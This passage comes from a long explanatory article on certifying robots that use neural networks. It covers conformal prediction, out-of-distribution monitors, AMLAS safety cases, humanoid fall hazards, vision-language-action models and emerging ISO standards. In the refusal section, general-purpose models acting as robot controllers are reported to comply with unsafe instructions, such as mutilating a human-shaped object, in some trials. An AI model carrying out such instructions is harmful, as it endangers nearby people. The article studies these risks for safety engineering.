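The guarantee depends on the next approach coming from the same process as the other nine. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Only two of those places are below 0.61, so the chance of a miss is at most 20%. This limit holds for any network, however bad, but a poor network gets a low threshold and the arm keeps stopping unnecessarily.

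Conformal prediction saves little testing when the accepted miss rate, α, is very low. With n examples, if (n + 1)α is less than 1, the only threshold with a guarantee is one that keeps the arm permanently stopped. At ten approaches an hour, PL d allows one miss in ten million approaches, so the developer would need 9,999,999 examples. The threshold would then be the lowest score among them, and a single recording with an unusually low score could make the arm stop too often to be usable.

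The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of examples the developer might have collected. With nine examples, there is a 7% chance that the resulting threshold misses more than 40% of workers. A larger set makes this much less likely, but the misses may still fall mainly on one group. If 1% of approaches are by workers in welding masks, a detector could miss every one of them and still keep its overall miss rate below 5%. The developer can set a separate threshold for people in masks, but has to think of masks first and collect enough examples.

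Domain shift breaks the symmetry, because the next approach no longer comes from the same process. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues measured the effect in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), using data on the noise of aircraft wings. After they changed the mix of test cases, prediction ranges designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only about 82% of the time. Giving more weight to the examples that resembled the new cases restored the 90%, but setting the weights requires knowing how the mix has changed. At the bench, nobody would know this for a kind of clothing that had never appeared before.

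The threshold could instead adapt during use, falling after every miss and rising again slowly. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès showed in 2021 that such a rule keeps the long-run error rate on target even when the data change. But the rule only works if the system receives feedback about its mistakes, and the first sign that a robot arm has missed a worker might be a collision.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

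A second kind of monitor is designed to detect inputs that differ from the training data, so that the arm can stop even when the object in view has not been identified. A simple version treats low confidence from the network as a warning. Another records the network's internal activity for each training image, then raises an alarm if the activity for a new image is more than a chosen distance from the nearest recorded patterns.

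The developer can measure how often familiar images cause false alarms, and that rate restricts the choice of distance. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If 1% of familiar images triggered an alarm, and the alarms were spread evenly, the arm would stop about every three seconds. To have only one false stop an hour, the monitor would have to accept 99.999% of familiar images. A distance limit that generous will also let through more unfamiliar images. Requiring several alarms in a row before stopping the arm would help, but the arm would react more slowly.

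The developer cannot measure how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will catch, because no test set represents every input that might turn up. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that in several broad settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, although some practical tasks may be easier.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, describes models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on. A monitor based on those estimates would have accepted the house numbers as familiar.

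Domain shift also causes the opposite problem, in which a monitor rejects inputs the detector can handle. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many monitors on a task that included familiar objects in unfamiliar styles or conditions. A good monitor should accept a known object in a blurred photograph but reject an unknown object. Performance dropped markedly because the monitors often flagged a change of conditions as a new kind of object. For the arm, this would mean stopping in low winter sun even though the detector could still detect the worker.

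Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. The monitor might classify an image of a worker tying a shoe as familiar, and the detector might still miss the worker, as in the tests by Kurzidem and colleagues.

### Building the argument

Proofs, test results and monitors each support only part of the claim that a robot is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for writing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. They designed it mainly for supervised learning that ends before the system enters service.

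The method has six stages, which Hawkins and colleagues illustrate partly with a car that has to detect pedestrians:

1. **Scope.** The engineers state what the component must do for the car to be safe. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it and place them correctly. If a conventional sensor does part of this job, they can ask less of the network.
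2. **Requirements.** They translate this into something measurable, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 93% and locating them to within five pixels, in any pose and across a stated range of lighting. Experts or simulations then check that a component meeting these requirements would make the car safe.
3. **Data.** They specify which data they need and collect three separate sets, for development, internal testing and final verification. The people who collect the third set look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep the data hidden from its developers.
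4. **Learning.** The developers train several candidate models, record why they made each choice, and test the candidates. If bright sunlight causes many errors, they go back to the third stage and collect more sunny images.
5. **Verification.** People who are independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, proof or both. They might blur parts of the images to imitate dirt on the lens, and find out how much the model tolerates.
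6. **Deployment.** The engineers install the model in the car, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and log erroneous behaviour.

At each stage, the engineers also complete a template that links claims to evidence. The claim that the model meets its safety requirements might rest on one claim about its accuracy and another about how it handles changing light, each supported by a test report. A reader can trace any claim to its evidence, much as an auditor of conventional software traces a requirement to a line of code.

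The second stage is the hardest to do convincingly. The 93% is only an illustration, but for a real car somebody would have to explain why the chosen figure is high enough. Kurzidem and colleagues could not derive definite performance requirements for their person detector at the start, and they recommend revising the requirements during development. This is practical, but it tempts developers to lower the requirement until the model meets it.

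Checking that the data are complete is also laborious. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations (43 × 7 × 7 × 8), and the engineers have to explain why any missing ones do not matter.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies all of AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence and documentation, to an emergency brake for pedestrians in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to a simulated vehicle that learns to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, while spending as little time as possible in unsafe zones. Both papers show that engineers can carry out the method, but neither provides accident figures to show whether it makes machines safer.

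### Can a good argument hide weak evidence?

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who wrote the safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the people responsible treated the work as complete.

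Nancy Leveson, an American safety researcher, warns more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their argument. A well-organised document may then make everyone more confident in the system without making it safer.

Kurzidem and colleagues claim that nine images in a row would satisfy PL b, but their calculation works only if the misses are independent, which seems unlikely. The white paper states this condition openly. In a long safety case, though, the claim would look well supported by a measured miss rate, a short calculation and a limit from a standard, and a hurried reader could easily overlook the condition.

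Supporters of safety cases reply that a good one makes its gaps visible. AMLAS requires engineers to write down their assumptions and justify any mismatch between the data they wanted and the data they obtained. Its templates leave some claims open, including the claim that the test equipment behaves enough like the real system. A certifier can spot this missing support more easily than in separate test reports and ask for it, but someone still has to provide it.

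Having independent reviewers challenge the argument is probably the better protection. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent the more critical the model is, with a separate organisation doing it at the highest level. Some safety engineers go further and let reviewers attach objections to individual claims. The developer must answer these objections before the claim counts. A reviewer of the nine-image argument could demand evidence that the misses are independent. This works only if reviewers have the time and expertise to find the objection, and if the developer cannot replace them with more agreeable reviewers.

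Other researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such methods in 2017 and found that each could give implausible results, such as high confidence despite missing or contrary evidence. A rough calculation can still show why doubts about the argument matter. Suppose a safety case concludes that the detector misses one approach in ten million, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the true rate is one in a thousand. The expected miss rate is then

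0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is a hundred times the rate claimed in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Testing the detector more precisely would hardly change the result unless it also reduced that doubt.

### What a certifier could accept for the gearbox arm

If a robot uses a neural network to detect the worker at the bench, the certifier has to establish several things, and proof, monitoring and structured arguments help with different ones.

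| What the certifier must establish | Proof | Conformal prediction | Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's requirements follow from the hazard | No | No | No | Yes, if reviewers accept the reasoning |
| Tiny changes to a tested image do not hide the worker | Yes, if a verifier can handle the network | No | No | Only by citing proofs or tests |
| The network misses few enough workers in the stated conditions | No | Yes on average, but PL d needs about 10 million examples | No | Only by citing tests |
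| The arm stops when conditions change | No | No | Sometimes, at an unknown rate | Only by citing tests of the monitor |
| A detection always triggers the brake | Yes, for the conventional software | No | No | Only by citing proofs and tests of the whole system |

The third row remains the obstacle, but the safety case can change the number in it. Suppose the factory keeps a conventional laser scanner, which misses one approach in a thousand because the worker reaches in above its beam. The two sensors together will miss no more than one approach in ten million if the network misses no more than one in 10,000 of those that get past the scanner. Testers can stage such approaches with many different workers, clothes and poses. By the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 staged approaches without a miss, instead of 30 million.

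## What is missing for humanoids and other robots controlled by general-purpose models?

The arm at the gearbox bench can stop safely by standing still, and the integrator knows the arm's tasks in advance. A two-legged robot may fall on someone when it stops, and a robot that takes spoken instructions through a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks to assess. As of December 2026, no humanoid appears to be certified for unfenced work among people, and the international safety standard for such robots in industry is still being developed.

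### When standing still is not safe

A humanoid has to correct its posture constantly to stay upright. Engineers call this actively controlled stability, because the balance lasts only while the control system works. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, add that it may topple even with every joint braked, since a locked pose is not necessarily a balanced one. Their report, from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid, uniform pole of length L, its head would reach the floor at

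v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s

This figure is rough because a real humanoid would bend as it fell. But a Class I robot under ISO 10218 may weigh at most 10 kg and move at 0.25 m/s at most.

A humanoid's balance is therefore part of its safety system. If it learned to balance through training, even its emergency stop depends on the learned software, so a certifier cannot set that software aside as they can with the arm.

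*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* shows which part of the usual certified design does not work for a humanoid. A Siemens emergency-stop system ends by physically disconnecting the motors with switches called contactors. A balancing robot cannot use that step because it would fall if its motors lost power. The engineers put an industrial controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid, alongside its balancing software, to receive the safety signals. The G1's computer is not safety-rated, and the balancing software still has to carry out the stop, so the paper does not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the whole chain.

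Prather and Keller's report includes an example scale of how robots could respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. Each response has its own weakness:

| Level | What the robot does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every part | It collapses |
| 1 | Applies its brakes | It topples in a locked pose |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | It curls up against someone standing close by |
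| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state | It misjudges the surroundings |
| 4 | Always moves so that a collapse would not endanger anyone | It loses track of where someone is |

The more protective responses need more sensing and software, which gives the certifier more to examine.

Keeping people at a distance is a simpler protection. Prather and Keller describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed and direction. If someone comes near, the robot plants both feet and stays almost motionless. For a robot that walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs one second to reach a stable stance, the separation formula gives 2.56 m with the allowances used for the arm. Adding the robot's height brings this to about 4.2 m. People would have to stay out of 55 square metres of floor, compared with 12 for the arm, so nobody could work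 at the same bench as the humanoid.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid halfway through a step may be unable to stop safely even if nothing is wrong with it. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, therefore try to predict whether a stop would succeed. Their fallback controller brings the robot to a stable standing pose with both feet on the ground. For each state x, they define

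V(x) = P(the robot reaches the standing pose in time, with no failure on the way, if the stop begins in x)

Failures include falls, forbidden collisions and joints moving beyond their limits. The researchers record states from a real robot at work, recreate them in a simulator and run the fallback controller from each one. They label each run a success or a failure, then train a neural network to predict V. Most states are easy to stop from, so the researchers concentrate further simulations on those where the network makes the largest errors. In use, the monitor starts stopping the robot whenever the predicted V falls below a threshold α.

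With α = 0.99, even a perfectly accurate monitor would accept states from which one stop in 100 fails. If approaching workers triggered ten stops an hour, all from such states, one would fail every ten hours on average. Reaching PL d would take about 30 million faultless trials, as for the person detector. The simulator would also have to reproduce details such as friction under the feet accurately enough for the result to apply to the real robot.

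Unlike the simple safety layer that supervises the arm, this monitor is itself a neural network, and the stop depends on a balancing controller. Sun and colleagues limit the method to a known task and environment. Their test on a real G1 shows that a monitor trained in simulation can run on a physical robot, but not that the monitor meets any performance level.

Even a successful stop can create a hazard. Changliu Liu, who leads the laboratory that developed the monitor, warns in the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* that returning to the neutral pose is not always safe, because the robot might be holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people. Once the robot is standing still, someone may have to attach it to a support harness before switching it off.

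### Instructions nobody listed in advance

Robots without legs can also have open-ended jobs. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the housing on the shelf" directly into movements. Developers usually make a VLA by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further on demonstrations of robot tasks. They can also connect a general-purpose language model to a robot without this further training and let the model choose actions through software tools.

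For such a robot, a developer would struggle to write the application domain definition that TÜV Austria's scheme requires. If the robot knows 20 actions, 50 objects and 50 places, users can combine them into 50,000 instructions:

20 × 50 × 50 = 50,000

If a robot can be given 50,000 different instructions, showing 99.9% reliability on each one separately would take about 3,000 faultless runs per instruction, or 150 million in total. For two instructions in a row, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and the first task may leave the room in a state that makes the second one dangerous.

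Testers could draw a random sample instead, but they would need to know how often users will give each instruction. Nobody knows this before the robot enters service, and these frequencies will change as users discover what the robot can do. An average over all instructions could also hide a very dangerous one that users rarely give.

The hazards also depend on the setting. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes this point about robots that use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. It explains that classical robot safety often assumes engineers can set the constraints beforehand, such as the space an arm must not enter. But carrying a cup of water is harmless beside a sink and dangerous above an open electrical cabinet, even if the robot moves in the same way. The paper concludes that no single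 safety mechanism reliably handles all such failures.

Standard test tasks would help buyers compare robots, but Prather and Keller acknowledge that nobody can test every action a humanoid might perform. No one has proved that a robot that does well on standard tests will also do well at real work.

### Do robot models refuse dangerous instructions?

A robot that reliably refused dangerous instructions would need less testing on those instructions. But *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) points out that VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, so their training on robot tasks doesn't teach them to decline a command they can carry out.

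*HazardArena* (2026) examines whether such models can tell what they can do from what they should refuse to do. Paired scenes are useful because a robot that fails at a dangerous task may just be clumsy. At the gearbox bench, a tester could ask a robot to put a spray can on a shelf, and then on a hot plate at the same height. If it puts the can on the shelf but refuses to put it on the hot plate, it has probably responded to the danger. If it fails at both, the tester learns nothing about its judgement.

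Some earlier tests put the harm in the instruction, so a model could refuse without looking at the scene. *Look Before You Jump In* argues instead for tests in which the scene reveals the hazard and the model has to act. Such tests are closer to what could go wrong at a workbench, where a worker might ask a robot to do something ordinary without noticing that a colleague's hand is in the way.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six general-purpose models as robot controllers, using four unsafe instructions involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. These models evidently bring some judgement from their general training, but refusing most of the time is far from a safety function. If a model refused 90% of the time and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would still give a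 65% chance that it complied at least once:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The researchers also used a guard that kept every command within the robot arms' operating limits. Such a guard can prevent movements that are too fast or reach too far, but not a slow, permitted movement that pushes something flammable against a burner.

Refusal is also the wrong response to many hazards. If a worker asks for a gearbox housing, the robot should bring it without hitting anyone, so refusal tests need to be paired with tests of how carefully the robot carries out acceptable tasks.

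### What a 96% success rate leaves out

Robots controlled by general-purpose models have become useful enough for factory trials. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

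Neither figure is a rate of dangerous failure. If the packing robot handles 30 parts an hour, a 96% success rate means 1.2 failures an hour, but most of these are probably dropped or misplaced parts. The PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour would allow no more than one in 1.2 million of the robot's failures to be dangerous. The success rate does not show whether the actual share is higher or lower than that.

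A successful attempt can also be dangerous. The robot might pack a part correctly while its elbow passes a few centimetres from a worker's head, or step backwards into someone and then finish the job. Even a perfect score on 100 attempts would only show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails less than about 3% of the time.

Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor way to express the hazards of instability, because whether a robot keeps its balance depends on what it is doing and where. They consider success rates more suitable for such behaviour. A certifier could still connect the two by counting how often each dangerous situation arises. Suppose the robot has to stop for people ten times an hour, one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall, and someone is in the way in one fall out of five:

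10 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.002 dangerous falls per hour

That is one every 500 hours, or 2,000 times the PL d limit, and the robot could still pack 96% of its parts correctly.

To calculate such a rate from real use, the operator would have to record:

- how long people were close enough for the robot to hit them or fall on them
- every stop, how long it took and whether the robot reached a stable pose
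- every fall, near-fall and unplanned contact, including where people were and how hard any contact was
- every time a person stepped in, since that may have prevented an accident
- the task, the surroundings and the software version.

The record would also have to include harmless falls in empty areas, because the same fall could injure someone in a busier place. An operator who reported only injuries would learn about the problem much later.

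### Barriers, working hours and injuries

Agility Robotics has one of the longer working records among humanoid makers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit robots work at nine customer sites, including Toyota and Schaeffler facilities, and that the company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Earlier models had to work behind physical barriers. In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without such barriers.

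Even if no dangerous failure occurred in those 65,000 hours, the rule of three would only put the rate below

3 / 65,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 46 times the PL d limit. The record also provides little evidence of how the robots behave around people, because the earlier models worked behind barriers and the new model has a different leg design and new sensors. Digit 5 uses AI to recognise when people are nearby and can stop or sit down in response. Agility says a software-based safety mechanism controls this response, but the launch report mentions no certificate for it.

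The industry as a whole could soon accumulate enough hours. The research firm Counterpoint expects makers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If each ran for 60 hours without a fault, the total would reach the 3 million hours needed for PL d. However, those hours would come from different robots running different software, and many would be spent in laboratories or at demonstrations.

Reports of injuries from humanoids are scarce. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute mentions a video in which a humanoid accidentally kicked a child, who was not seriously hurt. The scarcity of reports does not show that humanoids are safe, because few have worked close to people and videos show only what someone happened to film.

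In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had fired him for poor performance. The lawsuit is evidence of a disagreement inside one company, but it does not show that a robot injured anyone.

In October 2026, Koetsier expected humanoids to start working without barriers within 18 months, although the standards for this were not ready (*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*).

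### Which standards are on the way?

Existing standards leave a gap for humanoids in factories, as the British trade association MTA explained when it invited comments on a proposed new standard in 2025. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. Prather and Keller found one US standard, R15.08-1, whose scope does not exclude legged robots, but its stability rules cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the robot's base.

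The proposal became ISO 25785-1. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage and ISO had opened a consultation on it, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, a component maker involved in the work, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a European version is also planned. If the Commission lists that version as a harmonised standard, it could give makers a presumption of conformity with EU machinery law.

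ISO 25785-1 will cover robots with actively controlled stability, whether they have legs or wheels. Its scope includes all significant hazards of their intended use and foreseeable misuse, so it has to address falls. It will apply only where the public has little or no access. A separate Part 2 will cover how integrators use the robots in particular applications.

The published scope does not mention learned control. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says the working group wants the standard to define safety outcomes and let makers choose the technical means, partly because AI-driven control is changing so quickly. But certifiers would still need a way to test whether a learned controller achieves a required outcome, such as not falling on people.

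The revision of ISO 13482, which covers robots in shops, care homes and private houses, is further along. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists it as a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. Prather and Keller note that the 2014 edition refers to wheelchair tests for stability, which do not suit a robot that can step to avoid falling. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft of the revision, has separate clauses on power failure, instability during travel, instability after a collision, and autonomous decisions, as well as an annex on how well safety functions must perform.

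ISO has also started work on *Humanoid robot datasets*, a working draft as of April 2026, which covers the data developers use to train, select and test models for humanoids, from planning the data to retiring them. Better data management would help an auditor trace where a model came from, but it would not show how often the robot falls.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft Chinese plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including standards for test methods and safety governance. In June 2026, the government had launched a programme to prepare for deployment on the scale of 10,000 robots, so factories may receive large numbers of humanoids before most of these standards exist.

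### Can touch sensors and separate controllers solve the problem?

The Italian company Generative Bionics is trying to make its humanoid safe without relying on AI alone. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes the robot, Gene.01, which has an independent safety control system and a skin that senses force, pressure, contact, temperature and nearby objects. Daniele Pucci, the company's chief executive, distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case. Tests in a working shipyard should begin in early 2027.

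Touch sensing can detect a person the cameras cannot see, such as a worker behind the robot. If the robot's skin registers light contact early enough, the robot can pull its arm back before the force becomes harmful. But touch sensing cannot do much once the robot has begun to fall. Limiting motor force does not solve this either, because gravity supplies the energy.

Existing force limits may not apply to humanoids. Prather and Keller explain that the limits for collaborative robots come from work on single arms with a stable base, and that nobody yet knows the right limits for a whole humanoid. The collaborative-robot limits also assume that a person and a robot are deliberately working together, but a walking robot could bump into a passer-by who does not expect contact.

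A separate safety controller has clearer benefits because it can limit the robot's speed, keep it out of certain areas and trigger a stop if the general-purpose model malfunctions. On a wheeled humanoid with a wide, heavy base, it might also be able to cut the power safely, as it could on a fixed arm. On a two-legged robot, the controller still needs the balancing software to carry out the stop, so that software remains part of the safety function.

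Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that a warehouse cannot put walls around each of 150 robots, and that experience in industry will eventually lead to robots in homes. Koetsier reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit is more cautious. Cass thinks makers need to learn from every unexpected situation and failure, and that the systems for doing this are about a decade less advanced for humanoids than for driverless cars. iMerit has a commercial interest in that argument, but people can indeed learn little about rare failures from a polished demonstration.

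Prather and Keller recommend gaining experience with humanoids around people while engineers develop tests and safety limits, rather than letting the lack of standards block the robots entirely. They also suggest physical protection that works even if the robot loses its balance, such as soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags, or an overhead gantry in hazardous areas. A gantry could catch the robot when its software fails, but the robot could then work only where the factory had installed one.
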